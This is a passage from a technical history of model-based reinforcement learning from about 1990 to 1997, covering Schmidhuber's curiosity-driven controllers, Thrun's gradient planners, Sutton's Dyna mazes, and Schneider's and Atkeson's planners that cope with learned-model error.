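In the 1991 paper, a separate module therefore learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate after a new observation. The coin soon yields no reward, because the model's predictions of it stop improving. In a simulated world with 100 states, some reacting predictably and some at random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. Schmidhuber uses the reliability estimate to decide where to collect data, but not to discount doubtful predictions when the controller is deciding how to act.

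Better exploration cannot fix every error in such a model. A network trained to minimize squared error in a noisy environment learns to predict the average outcome. If an obstacle is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, the network predicts one in the middle, where none ever appears. Schmidhuber judged in 2015 that planning with his early models could work well only in deterministic or nearly deterministic environments.

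### Flip-flops, poles and a moving eye

Two students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran the experiments for the paper on the two networks. In one experiment, the controller had to behave like a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, so the right output depended on earlier inputs. The controller was never told the right output and only received pain after a wrong one. The networks were tiny, with three non-input units in the controller and four in the model, and the model's learning rate was ten times the controller's. In 20 of 30 runs, the parallel version found an acceptable solution in under a million time steps. Schmidhuber attributes the slow progress to the fact that the system had to discover gradients that are already available in supervised learning. He does not say whether the other ten runs ended in deadlock or were merely slower.

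An experiment with a movable artificial eye gives better evidence on imperfect models. The eye had about 40 input units, with high resolution in the center and low resolution at the edges, and moved over a 512 × 512 pixel image. It had to end a series of about 30 moves and rotations with a particular part of an object in view. The model could not predict exactly what would come into view, because the object might be anywhere. Schmidhuber thought exact prediction was unnecessary as long as the inner product of the model's gradient and the true gradient tended to be positive, which is the right-direction condition from the previous section.

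With a frozen model, the controller learned correct sequences of movements even though the model's predictions were often wrong. When Schmidhuber trained both networks at once, two ordinary deterministic networks failed to learn the task. With adaptive randomness, the system learned it, and the model became accurate only in the situations that the controller usually met. This comparison is the most direct evidence in these papers that the randomness helps, but he gives no success rates for it and does not show that deadlock caused the deterministic networks to fail.

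The pole-balancing experiment withheld the velocities of the cart and the pole, so the controller had to infer them from past positions. The best results came when Schmidhuber replaced the learned model with a "perfect model", the equations of the simulated cart. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps, and attempts from favorable starting positions could last more than 3,000. The system never learned to balance the pole indefinitely.

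This suggests that errors in the learned model had been limiting the controller, but doesn't prove it, since the paper gives no figures for the learned model on this task. Hand-written equations also change several things at once, because they need no training time, aren't subject to forgetting, and include the effects of actions that nobody has tried. The comparison also doesn't show that the controller had been exploiting the learned model. And since the pole still fell with perfect equations, model errors weren't the only difficulty. Schmidhuber says that gradient methods are impractical when a long time passes between an action and its consequences.

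cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*, a modern reimplementation of the task, gives some idea of what a learned model does here. It differs from the original in several ways, including a newer optimizer and a penalty at every step instead of pain at failure. The controller trains entirely on 50-step rollouts in the model. With a model trained only on random behavior, balancing stalled at about 150 steps, however long the controller trained. The remedy was to alternate. After a round of controller training, the program recorded 200 runs of the current controller with some noise added, mixed them with as many random runs, and continued training the model on both.

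In one of ten random initializations, this let the controller reach 1,000 steps in all 30 test episodes. None of the other nine reached 1,000 even once with the default settings. Missing data about the controller's own behavior was therefore an obstacle, but not the only one.

The extension that minimizes predicted pain did well on an easier version of the task, in which the controller received the velocities as input. The model predicted four kinds of pain separately, two for the ends of the track and two for the pole falling to either side. All five runs produced a trial of more than 30,000 steps after at most 750 failures. For comparison, Schmidhuber cites an earlier system by Charles Anderson that needed over 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps. So a controller that works from predictions alone can do well if it keeps acting in the environment, where each false prediction of safety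 ends in a failure that the model can learn from.

### Improving a plan through copies of the model

The same year, Sebastian Thrun, then at Germany's national research center for computer science, took a different approach with his colleagues Möller and Linden. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, they complain that a controller trained through a model always lags behind the model, because the model has to learn something first. They instead use the model's gradients to improve a plan at the moment of acting.

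A plan is a sequence of N actions. The planner computes its rollout with a chain of N copies of the model, one for each action. Each copy also predicts a reinforcement, the feedback for that step. The planner then computes how

E = ½ Σ g(τ) · (r* − r̂(τ))²

changes with each action, and adjusts all the actions in small steps to reduce it. Here r* is the desired reinforcement, r̂(τ) is the prediction for step τ, and g(τ) is a weight. After a fixed number of adjustments, the robot carries out the first action only. The planner then starts again from the state that the robot has actually reached.

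The starting plan comes from an *experience network*, which learns to imitate the planner's results. It resembles a controller, but its output is only a first proposal. As the network improves, the planner needs fewer adjustments.

The error in this formula is a predicted performance error, and the model generates the whole rollout, so real pain does not protect the planner as it does Schmidhuber's controller. Because the planner uses the latest model, that model's current errors also directly affect the actions. The planner limits the damage by looking only a few steps ahead and starting each plan from a real state.

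In the main demonstration, a simulated robot arm had to reach a rolling ball. The planner looked four steps ahead and adjusted each plan nine times. The arm cut across to where the ball was going, whereas an arm that minimized its distance to the ball at every moment would have chased it from behind. Thrun and colleagues could also make the arm approach from above by changing the objective, without retraining either network. They doubled the number of adjustments for this task because the experience network's proposals no longer suited it. A first test on a real arm with a camera gave similar results. They report no error rates for either arm.

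The weights in this task were g(τ) = 1.3^τ, so the prediction for the fourth step counted about 2.2 times as much as the one for the first. The planner needs increasing weights like these to choose a shortcut over a chase, but they also give the most influence to the prediction that has passed through the most copies of an imperfect model.

Thrun and colleagues knew that model error limits how far ahead it makes sense to look. They propose extending the plan until the model's current error on its training data exceeds the first action's effect on the prediction. For example, if the model is typically off by 0.08 and the first action changes the predictions for successive steps by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04, the planner should look three steps ahead. The planner has already computed these effects as gradients, so the rule adds almost no computation.

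The rule is sensible for small errors within the range of the data, but it would not stop a planner from leaving that range. The straight line in the first example fit its data closely and sloped steeply, so it would easily pass the test all the way to u = 3. The rule also counts a prediction as more reliable when the gradient is large, but in the humanoid experiments in *Trust What Repeats*, the largest gradients were the least reliable. Thrun and colleagues say only that variable lengths "might" solve the problem of choosing N, and they report no experiment comparing them with fixed lengths.

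In pole balancing, the reinforcement was binary (the pole had fallen or it hadn't). The better the model learned this sharp step, the flatter it became on either side, until the gradient vanished. Thrun and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same data with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that smooths a network's response. They used the accurate model for predictions and the smooth one for gradients. Looking four steps ahead was then enough to balance the pole for more than 20,000 steps from most random starting positions. With random pushes, the pole fell after ten steps on average.

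They note that the planner ignores everything beyond its last step and that gradient descent can get stuck in local minima. They suggest trying other search methods. A more thorough search would help with local minima, but it would also be more likely to find plans that score well only because the model is wrong.

### Steering toward the model's errors

Rewarding the controller for prediction errors may not break a deadlock. The output that predicts the model's error is also learned, and it has data only on actions the controller has taken. If the controller always does the same thing and the model predicts the outcome perfectly, the network may well predict low error for every action, which would give the controller no reason to try anything else.

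Thrun and Möller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, close this gap with a *competence map*, a network that estimates the model's error for any state and action. At each step, the network trains on the error just observed. It then trains, at a low learning rate, on five random state-action pairs, with the largest possible error as the target. The estimated error therefore drifts upward wherever the robot has not been for a while. As a result, the map gives high error estimates by default to untried actions and to regions that the model may have forgotten. Sutton's exploration bonus, from the same period, also favors what the agent has not tried recently, but it keeps a separate record for every state and action, which is impossible when both are continuous.

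Actions come from gradient descent on a mixture of two objectives:

E = (1 − Γ) · E_explore + Γ · E_exploit

The first term is one minus the estimated model error, so reducing it sends the robot where the estimated error is highest. The second is the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal. Thrun and Möller use "exploitation" to mean the ordinary use of a model to reach a goal, and the term doesn't imply that the model is wrong.

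A fixed mixture could leave the robot standing still when the two objectives favor opposite directions. Γ therefore depends on its own previous value and on how much the action being considered would change each objective. This feedback gives Γ two stable states, near 0 and near 1, so the robot either explores or heads for the goal until the balance between the objectives clearly favors switching.

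Thrun and Möller tested this on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle, with equally good paths on both sides. A run ended if the robot hit something.

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Paths found | Model error (initially 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Always heading for the goal | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Guided by the competence map | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

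Random behavior produced the worst model, because the robot kept crashing into the obstacle and saw little else. This is evidence against relying on random data, as the sequential method does. After a little random behavior at the beginning, the robot that always headed for the goal found one path and stayed with it. Its model was accurate along that path and inaccurate elsewhere, which is a mild form of deadlock. This did no harm here because the other path was no better, but the robot would not have discovered a better path if there had been one.

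The competence map reduced the crash rate from 73% to 27%, partly because the robot stopped exploring when the model predicted a collision. That safeguard is weakest where the robot explores, because the map sends it to the places where the model's predictions are least accurate. The robot would also keep returning to regions where the environment is random, because the map estimates the model's error instead of its improvement. Thrun and Möller included a setting that gives less weight to observed errors and more to the lack of recent visits, but they did not use it in this experiment.

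The method also tries to explore more or less everything. Thrun and Möller accept this for a single room but say that many problems have too many states to visit even once. For those, they suggest exploring only regions relevant to the task, but they don't say how a robot could judge the relevance of a region it has modeled badly.

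## Sutton's Dyna: planning with an outdated model of a maze

In a small maze, a program can keep a separate record for every action in every cell, so it doesn't need a network to estimate where its model is unreliable. Sutton described a family of systems called Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) and tested them on small mazes. The model was a lookup table, so it had no slopes that could be wrong, and new data about one cell could not overwrite the predictions for another. But the table would be out of date if the maze changed while the agent was elsewhere.

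### Real steps and imagined steps

The version called Dyna-Q stores a number Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. It estimates the discounted reward for taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterward. When a step leads from x to y with reward r, the program makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a))

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions b available in y. This is Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced the year before. Dyna-Q adds a model to it. At every time step, the program does the following:

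1. It takes the action with the highest Q in the current state.
2. It applies the update to the real outcome.
3. It records the outcome in the model table.
4. It picks a state and an action at random, looks up the predicted outcome, and applies the same update to that. It does this k times.

Planning therefore needs no separate algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the number of imagined steps as controlling how much the agent relies on its model relative to new experience.

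Imagined steps speed up learning. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the value of its last action rises to 1 and all the others stay at 0. Without imagined steps, the next trip along the same path raises only the value of the action before that, to 0.9, so a path of 14 steps takes 14 trips to learn. Imagined steps can fill in the earlier values while the agent is still near the start. In Sutton's first maze, a grid of 6 by 9 cells, an older version of Dyna called Dyna-AHC generally found the best path by its fourth trip when it took 100 imagined steps for each real one.

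Each imagined transition is a single step from a state in the table, so the program never feeds one prediction into the next as it would in a rollout. A wrong entry can still distort the values of distant cells, because the updates spread its effect from each cell to its neighbors. Methods that branch short rollouts from real states descend from this design.

### One path closes, another opens

Sutton compared three systems, Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+, in two experiments with changing mazes. Each system took ten imagined steps per real step. Dyna-AHC stores its policy separately from its evaluations of the states. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to Dyna-Q for actions the agent has not tried for a long time.

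In the blocking maze, a short path led to the goal for the first 1,000 steps. Then it closed, and a longer path opened. In results averaged over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q systems reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps, while Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps that Sutton recorded after the change.

The outdated table entry for the closed path was an optimistic error, so the agent's plan led it to the new wall, where a single bump corrected the entry. The rest of the 800 steps probably went into correcting the values. After the bump, the model predicts that the blocked move leaves the agent where it is, so the update pulls the value of that move toward 0.9 times the value of the cell. But the nearby cells still have high values from the old path, and each is computed partly from the others, so they shrink only gradually. A 6-by-9 grid also has up to 216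 combinations of cell and action, so ten random imagined steps per real step reach any given combination only about once every 22 real steps.

Sutton does not explain why Dyna-AHC did so badly. One possible reason is that it chooses imagined actions using its current policy, so it mostly simulates actions that are already likely under that policy, while Dyna-Q chooses imagined actions at random. Sutton concludes only that the Dyna-Q design seems easier to adapt to changing environments, and that a thorough comparison would need more results.

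The shortcut maze began with only a long path, which all three systems had learned by step 3,000. A shorter path then opened, and the long one stayed open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two kept earning reward at the same rate.

This time the outdated entry was a pessimistic error. The table still showed a wall where the shortcut had opened, so no plan led there. More computation would not have helped, because extra imagined steps only make the values agree more closely with the same outdated table. As in Schmidhuber's deadlock, every step the agent took turned out as predicted.

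The blocking maze also contained an error of this kind, since the detour opened only when the short path closed. Dyna-Q could find the detour presumably because the old path no longer led to reward, which left the agent with no better plan to follow. In the shortcut maze, the old path still led to reward.

### A bonus for neglected actions

Dyna-Q+ replaces the reward r in the update with

r + ε√n

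where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried action a in state x for real, and ε is a small constant. Imagined tries do not reset n. The agent may also imagine actions it has never tried, which the model initially assumes pay nothing and leave the state unchanged.

The bonus deliberately adds an optimistic error to the model. The longer the agent stays away from a wall, the more the model overestimates the value of pushing against it, until the agent tries it and finds out what happens. This replaces a pessimistic error that would have lasted indefinitely with an optimistic one that a single real step can correct.

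For this to work, the bonus has to influence decisions made far from the wall. Suppose that γ is 0.9, ε is 0.001, and the known route takes 16 steps from the start. The route's value at the start is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The wall is next to a cell that is off the route and five steps from the start. In the model, the agent can push against the wall repeatedly and collect ε√n each time, which gives that cell a value of ε√n/(1 − γ), or 10ε√n. Imagined steps carry this value back one cell at a time, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step, so 59% of it reaches the start. If we ignore all other bonuses, the trip to the wall looks better than the known route once about 1,200 steps have passed without a real push. If the bonus affected only the choice among actions in the agent's current cell, it would have no effect until the agent happened to reach the cell next to the wall.

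If the wall is still there, the agent has wasted a trip. The push resets n to zero, so the bonus starts growing again and the agent eventually makes another trip. In the shortcut experiment, Dyna-Q+ learned the long path faster than the other two systems, because the bonus also draws the agent to actions it has never tried. But because of the wasted trips, it earned reward at a slightly lower rate than Dyna-Q over the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changes, it will eventually fall behind. Sutton suggests a second learning process that adjusts ε to how often the environment changes, but he did not test one.

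A simpler way to encourage exploration is to start every action with a high value and let experience lower it. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, point out that this conflicts with planning, because updates from the model also lower the values. An agent that plans thoroughly lowers them before they can encourage it to explore. Szita and Lőrincz instead put the optimism into the model, which at first predicts that every action leads to an imaginary "Garden of Eden" that gives a very high reward forever. After m real tries of an action, the predicted probability of getting there is 1/(m + 1). Planning cannot remove this optimism, because only real tries change the model.

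They tested the method in a 50-by-50 maze with a large reward in one corner and half as much in two others. It reached 99.8% of the best possible performance in all 20 runs, after about 31,000 steps. A bonus based on recency, like Sutton's, reached that level in only 9 of 20 runs and took about 69,000 steps. But this maze never changed, so the recency bonus had its usual drawback and no chance to help. The Garden of Eden would not reveal a shortcut that opened later, because its probability depends on how often the agent has tried an action, not on how recently.

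### From a bonus to a belief

The square root in Sutton's bonus is a rule of thumb for how uncertainty grows with time. Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, replaced it with a derivation based on dual control, the study of actions that both serve a goal and provide information about the system. Finding the exact Bayesian balance between the two purposes is generally intractable, so they computed an approximation based on certainty equivalence. It combines a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world with a way of turning that uncertainty into exploration. They applied it to two-dimensional mazes with movable barriers and compared its performance with Dyna's.

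Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002), in *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, explain that such an agent goes back to a barrier because it gradually forgets what it has learned about the dynamics and has a prior belief that a barrier will probably disappear. As the old observation fades, the agent relies more on this prior and tries to cross.

Ishii and colleagues' own method also forgets, but its prior is neutral. It estimates the probability that a barrier is in place as

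(τf + 1)/(τ + 2)

where f is the share of observations, weighted toward recent ones, in which the barrier was there. The number τ measures how much evidence the agent still has, and it shrinks by a constant factor after every trip. For example, with τ = 8 and a barrier that was there every time, the estimate is 0.90. If τ shrinks by 10% per trip and the agent doesn't check again, the estimate falls to 0.79 after ten trips, 0.66 after twenty and 0.51 after fifty. It levels off at one half, whereas Sutton's bonus grows without limit. Forgetting is still an active line of work. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) applies it to learned values and introduces new test environments for it, including a lunar lander whose target pad moves without any signal to the agent.

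How likely a shortcut must be to justify checking it depends on how many times the agent could use it. Suppose an open shortcut would save 6 steps per trip, and going there and finding it closed would add 12 steps. For a single trip, checking reduces the expected number of steps only if the probability that the shortcut is open is above 2/3. If the agent will make ten trips, including this one, a probability above 1/6 is enough.

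Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, criticize Sutton's bonus because it does not reflect how the agent could use what it finds out, and because it grows for every action, which leads to excessive exploration. They study hippocampal replay, in which a resting animal's brain reactivates sequences of places, and model it as Dyna-style planning. Their first simulation reproduced the shortcut problem. An agent that treated its model as certain spent 2,000 moves in a maze with a barrier. They then removed the barrier, and the agent kept taking the longer path for another 2,000 moves.

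They then gave the agent a probability that the barrier was in place and let it plan a few steps ahead over how that belief would change. The value of checking the barrier spread back to the start, so the agent went to check. When the barrier turned out to be there, the one-step updates did not carry the resulting drop in value far enough back, and the agent remained drawn to a neighboring cell whose value still included the old bonus. Updating a whole sequence of actions at once solved this. So even an agent with a correct model can act on an error that the model no longer contains, as Dyna-Q probably did for much of its 800 steps in the blocking maze.

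### Where the table runs out

Sutton lists the limits of his experiments. The states and actions were few enough to store in tables, and the agent could explore the whole maze. It always knew which state it was in. It chose its imagined steps at random, and every task ended at a goal. Sutton sees nothing in the Dyna design that prevents wider use.

The bonus is harder to extend than the rest, because n is useful only if the agent returns to the same state. This can fail even on a small grid. *Never Give Up* (2020) uses a maze of 21 by 21 cells in which every piece of wall is randomly given one of five colors at each time step. An agent that treats each image as a state will probably never see the same one twice, so everything looks equally new. *Never Give Up* addresses this by computing the bonus from a learned representation of what the agent can control, which leaves out the colors.

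A robot can control its joint angles and velocities, but they vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Dividing each variable into intervals makes counting possible again, but can produce too many cells to visit. An arm with seven joints has fourteen such variables, and ten intervals for each give 10¹⁴ cells. At 100 cells per second, visiting each once would take more than 30,000 years. Wider intervals reduce the number of cells but group together states in which the same action has different results. A controller for such a robot has to estimate its uncertainty about a new state from data on similar ones, as Thrun and Möller's competence map did.

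## Schneider's cart-pole and Atkeson's robot arm, 1996–1997: planners that seek out model error

A model of a continuous task can estimate its uncertainty from how much data it has near the point in question. In 1996 Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, used such a model to move a simulated cart quickly without dropping the pole balanced on it. A year later Atkeson, in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described how a robot arm learned to swing up a pendulum, and explained why planning with a learned model had caused so much trouble. Both systems refit their models after each trial, but Schneider's planner avoided actions with doubtful outcomes, while Atkeson let the plan depart from the model's predictions.

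### A fast cart and a pole that must stay up

Schneider had industrial production lines in mind. A typical line runs conservatively, so its records cover only a small range of operation. Managers want it to respond faster but can't lose much production while a controller learns how. The cart and pole pose a similar problem, because it is easy to balance the pole and to move the cart slowly but hard to move the cart fast.

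The cart starts 17 units from its target. The penalty for each time step is the sum of the squares of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, plus 0.01 times the square of the force on the cart. A cart standing still at the start therefore incurs a penalty of 289 per step. Dropping the pole ends the trial and adds a penalty of 1,000,000.

Schneider first fit a linear model to 20 data points from random pushes near the target and computed the best linear controller for that model. The controller kept the pole up and could bring the cart to the target from 10 units away, although the cart overshot several times before stopping. It failed from farther away. He then ran this controller from 1 unit away, with some noise in the force, to collect 50 data points for a more flexible model.

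The flexible model used locally weighted regression. To predict what a force will do in a given state, the program fits a regression to the stored data, weighting each point by exp(−d²/K), where d is the point's distance from the query and K determines how local the fit is. Schneider's version is Bayesian. It starts from a vague prior and returns a probability distribution over outcomes, which is narrow where there are many data points nearby and wide where there are few.

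The planner laid a grid of 9,801 points over the possible states and considered 15 forces at each. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost from state x to the end of the task, and L(x, u) the cost of one step. Ordinary dynamic programming finds V by repeating the update

V(x) ← min over u of [L(x, u) + V(f̂(x, u))]

where f̂(x, u) is the model's best guess at the next state. This treats the guess as certain. The resulting controller moved the cart safely from a distance of 12 but dropped the pole from farther out. The best path according to the model went through pole angles and angular velocities far from any of the 50 data points. So the flexible model had gained about 2 units over the linear controller. Schneider called this disappointing and thought it was probably common, since the available data usually cover a narrow region and it is difficult to collect a wider range safely.

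His cautious planner replaces the best guess with an average over the model's whole distribution:

V(x) ← min over u of [L(x, u) + E V(f(x, u))]

Any state outside the grid counts as a failure, so an action with a very uncertain outcome usually has some probability of incurring the 1,000,000 penalty. With the same 50 data points, this planner brought the cart in from 17 units without dropping the pole. Schneider added the data from that run to the model, planned again, and repeated this once more.

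| Controller | Data points | Cost from a distance of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | failed |
| Planner that trusts the model | 50 | failed |
| Cautious planner, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Cautious planner, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Cautious planner, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

In the first run, the pole never leaned more than 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees. The controller let the cart go far past the target because braking hard would have tilted the pole further. As data accumulated, the controller became more aggressive and the cost fell by about half in total, with no significant improvement after the third run. Schneider does not report the lowest possible cost, so it is unclear how much the remaining caution raised the final cost.

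The experiment is small, with three cautious runs in one simulation. But the comparison at 50 data points is unusually clean, because both planners had the same data and model and differed only in how they used the model's uncertainty.

### What caution can and can't do

Averaging over uncertainty does not by itself remove optimism. In the example with one action, the straight line predicts a payoff of 4.81 at u = 3. If we replace that number with a wide, symmetric distribution around 4.81, the average is still 4.81, so the controller still picks u = 3.

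The averaging works for the cart because dropping the pole adds far more to the cost than a good run saves. A 1% chance of failure adds 10,000 to the expected cost, which is more than the cost of the whole second run. Schneider says the method relies on a cost function that identifies the catastrophes. For tasks without catastrophes, he expects a simpler, more aggressive algorithm to do better. Later methods for agents that can't collect new data penalize uncertainty itself by subtracting a term for it from the reward.

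He also points out a flaw in the averaging. The update treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, but a smooth model of a smooth system makes nearly the same error at neighboring states. If the error at each step has standard deviation σ, the total error over 16 steps has standard deviation 4σ when the errors are independent and 16σ when they are identical. The planner can therefore underestimate how far a long maneuver might drift, although the controller observes the real state at every step and can correct some of the drift.

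The idea of caution comes from dual control, the field that Dayan and Sejnowski also drew on for their exploration bonus. Schneider describes a dual controller as combining three terms. The *deterministic* term assumes that the model is perfect and aims for the best performance. The *cautionary* term accounts for the model's current uncertainty. The *probing* term accounts for what the controller could learn, so it can favor an action that is risky or hurts performance now but provides data that will improve later decisions.

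Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, show how these terms interact in a system with a single unknown. Its state changes according to

next x = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

and the controller has two steps in which to keep x near zero without using large values of u. It doesn't know b, the effect of its own action, but has an estimate with mean −0.5 and variance 0.5.

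The need for caution is easiest to see at the last step. If x is currently 0 and effort costs u², the controller should minimize the average of (3.5 + bu)² + u². The solution is

u = −3.5 · mean(b) / (mean(b)² + variance(b) + 1)

which gives 1.0. A controller that treats the mean as the truth leaves out the variance and gets 1.4. The larger push is worse on average because it multiplies an unknown number, so it also makes the result more uncertain. At the first of the two steps, the controller that ignored uncertainty chose 2.53, and the one that combined all three terms chose 1.33. The best choice, which Bar-Shalom and Tse found through extensive simulation, was 1.63.

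In another case, the mean of b is zero, so a push is as likely to do harm as good. The deterministic and cautionary terms therefore both lead to u = 0. But without a push, the controller learns nothing about b, so caution leaves it just as uncertain at the next step. All four alternative methods in the comparison chose 0, with an average cost of 24.10. The controller with an explicit probing term chose 2.40 and reduced the average cost to 18.70, compared with 17.60 for the best possible choice. In the other six cases, caution outweighed probing.

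Schneider keeps the cautionary term and leaves out probing. He knew this was unusual, since most reinforcement learning methods encourage exploration, as Sutton's bonus does. He argues that planning with a fitted continuous model often causes too much exploration, and the controller then has to be restrained. A table has no estimate for an action until the agent tries it, but a regression makes predictions everywhere, so a planner that relies on those predictions can lead the agent into unfamiliar states even without a bonus.

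The cautious controller still collects new data because each run goes slightly beyond earlier ones. But this is not guaranteed to continue. If the model underestimates how well a faster maneuver would work, the controller might never try it.

### A robot arm that swings up a pendulum

Atkeson's robot was a hydraulic arm with seven joints. Its hand held the axis of a pendulum, which could rotate freely. The robot had to move its hand to swing the pendulum up from a hanging position and keep it balanced upright, a task that people also need practice to learn.

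The robot watched through a pair of cameras as a person swung a pendulum upright, then copied the movement of the person's hand. The pendulum did not get halfway up, because the robot's dynamics differ from the person's. The robot therefore needed a model of its own pendulum, and the failed imitation provided the first data for it.

Atkeson again used locally weighted regression, which requires very few assumptions about the physics. He first tried planning with differential dynamic programming, a standard method. It simulates the current plan forward through the model, then works backward along the predicted path, using the model's derivatives to improve each action. This worked well with a parametric model, which had a fixed structure and parameters that the robot estimated from data, but it did not work at all with the regression model.

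He gives several reasons. The method needs an initial path that obeys the model, which is hard to find. The forward simulation often diverges if the model is inaccurate or if the current controller fails to stabilize the pendulum. The derivatives are also often quite inaccurate early in learning.

He saw a general problem behind these difficulties, which is that "planners amplify modeling error". He wrote that planning "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost", and that some planners also use the model's derivatives, which amplify noise such as the fine ripple on the payoff.

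Atkeson's description of the first mechanism is an early explicit statement of model exploitation, a problem missing from Schmidhuber's 1990 list. He says that the search itself selects the model errors that make a plan look good.

Atkeson did not expect better data to solve the problem. A full model of how the arm responds to commands would have 21 inputs, three for each joint, and a robot makes too few trials to learn such a model accurately, even near a single successful movement. Waiting for an accurate model would make learning much slower. Deliberately oversmoothing the model would reduce the noise but lose some of the benefit of a flexible model. He preferred to keep the model as it was and change how strictly the planner followed it.

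### Turning obedience into a penalty

An ordinary planner chooses actions u₁, u₂, … to minimize the total cost

Σ C(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) at every step

where f is the learned model. The planner isn't free to choose the states, because the starting state, the actions and the model determine them. Atkeson's planner chooses the states and the actions separately, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

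Σ [C(xₖ, uₖ) + λ · |xₖ₊₁ − f(xₖ, uₖ)|²]

The term after λ is the squared difference between the next state in the plan and the next state the model predicts. The smaller λ is, the further the plan can depart from the model's predictions wherever this lowers the cost.

Because the penalty squares the departure at each step, many small departures are penalized less than one large departure of the same total size. Suppose the plan lasts two seconds with 60 steps per second, and its angles differ from the model's predictions by a total of 1.2 radians. If the whole difference occurs at one step, the penalty is 1.44λ. If it is spread evenly over the 120 steps, the penalty is 0.012λ. A plan can therefore depart far from the model in total with little penalty, as long as the departure at each step is small.

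The cost C was the squared distance between the plan and the person's movement, for both the pendulum and the hand, plus a penalty on the hand's acceleration. The second attempt raised the pendulum a little higher than the imitation had. The robot added the new data, planned again, and swung the pendulum up on its third trial. Atkeson reports that this behavior is quite repeatable.

He tried values of λ from 100 to 100,000 and found the exact value made little difference. Learning failed at λ = 0 because the model then had no influence on the plan. The optimal sequence of states was the person's movement, which the robot had already copied without success. Planning failed when λ was too high.

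The penalty may not have been solely responsible for the success, because Atkeson also stopped simulating the plan forward and switched to Powell's method, an optimizer that uses no derivatives. The second mechanism therefore could not affect the new planner. The failure at high λ suggests that following the model strictly was part of the problem, but the search may also have failed because a very large penalty confines good plans to a narrow valley, where a numerical search can get stuck even if the model is accurate.

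The robot learned separately to keep the pendulum upright. Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* describes pole balancing on the same kind of arm, with a controller computed from a learned linear model and no such penalty. After watching a person balance a pole for 30 seconds, the robot succeeded in a single trial, compared with 10 to 20 without the demonstration. In a separate test, it balanced a pole for more than an hour. Trusting the model was probably safer here because a balanced pole stays nearly upright, where the demonstration gave plenty of data and a linear model is a good approximation.

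Even so, Schaal had to remove one source of error first. The arm didn't execute commands exactly, and he could not reliably learn a model that took the hand's commanded acceleration as input. He used the acceleration that the cameras observed instead.

### When disobeying the model helps

One reason a plan can improve by ignoring the robot's only model of the pendulum is that the model can be too pessimistic. After the failed imitation, the model had no data on a pendulum near the top and had to extrapolate. Suppose it predicts slightly too little lift at every step. Then no plan that fits the model will reach the top, and the planner may produce only a feeble swing. A planner that treats the model as a soft constraint can spread the shortfall over many steps with little penalty. The robot then attempts the full movement and collects data where the model had none.

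A planner allowed to disobey its model may also be less likely to exploit the model's optimistic errors. A planner that must obey the model can lower its cost only by finding actions that the model predicts will do well, however odd they are. One that can disobey can also lower its cost by staying close to the demonstration and accepting a small penalty for departing from the model. A real pendulum made the demonstrated movement, so this moves the plan toward something physically possible, though not necessarily possible for this robot.

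Without such an anchor, the same method can produce wishful thinking. Take the earlier system in which the real outcome is 2u, the model predicts 3u, the target is 6, and effort costs u². The planner now chooses a planned outcome x along with the action, and minimizes

(6 − x)² + u² + λ(x − 3u)²

| λ | Action u | Outcome in the plan | Model's prediction | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disobedience allowed | 1.80 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 3.60 |
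| 1 | 1.64 | 5.45 | 4.91 | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

As λ falls, the planned outcome gets closer to the target while the real outcome gets further away. The model's predictions were already too favorable, and planning made them more so. At λ = 0, the plan is to do nothing, which the model predicts will reach the target. This was less of a danger with Atkeson's cost function because it specified a whole movement of the hand, so even a loosely constrained plan moved the hand sensibly.

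Psenka and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in their planner for image-based world models, and found that it could settle on a sequence of states that runs straight through a wall. They add random noise to the planned states to help the search escape from such plans. The planner lets its states depart from the model's predictions mainly to make the search easier, and it occasionally runs gradient descent through a whole rollout to bring the plan back in line with the model. This removes the path through the wall, but doesn't help if the model itself wrongly predicts a way through.

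Atkeson kept λ constant within each set of trials, but he suggests varying it from place to place according to the model's confidence. If λ were small wherever the model is unsure, the plan would be penalized least for assuming a good outcome in unfamiliar regions, so the planner would have more reason to enter them. Schneider's planner has less reason to enter them because it also counts the bad outcomes. Boldness suits a pendulum that swings harmlessly back down after a failed attempt, but a production line calls for the caution of Schneider's planner.

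### Learning from the controller's own failures

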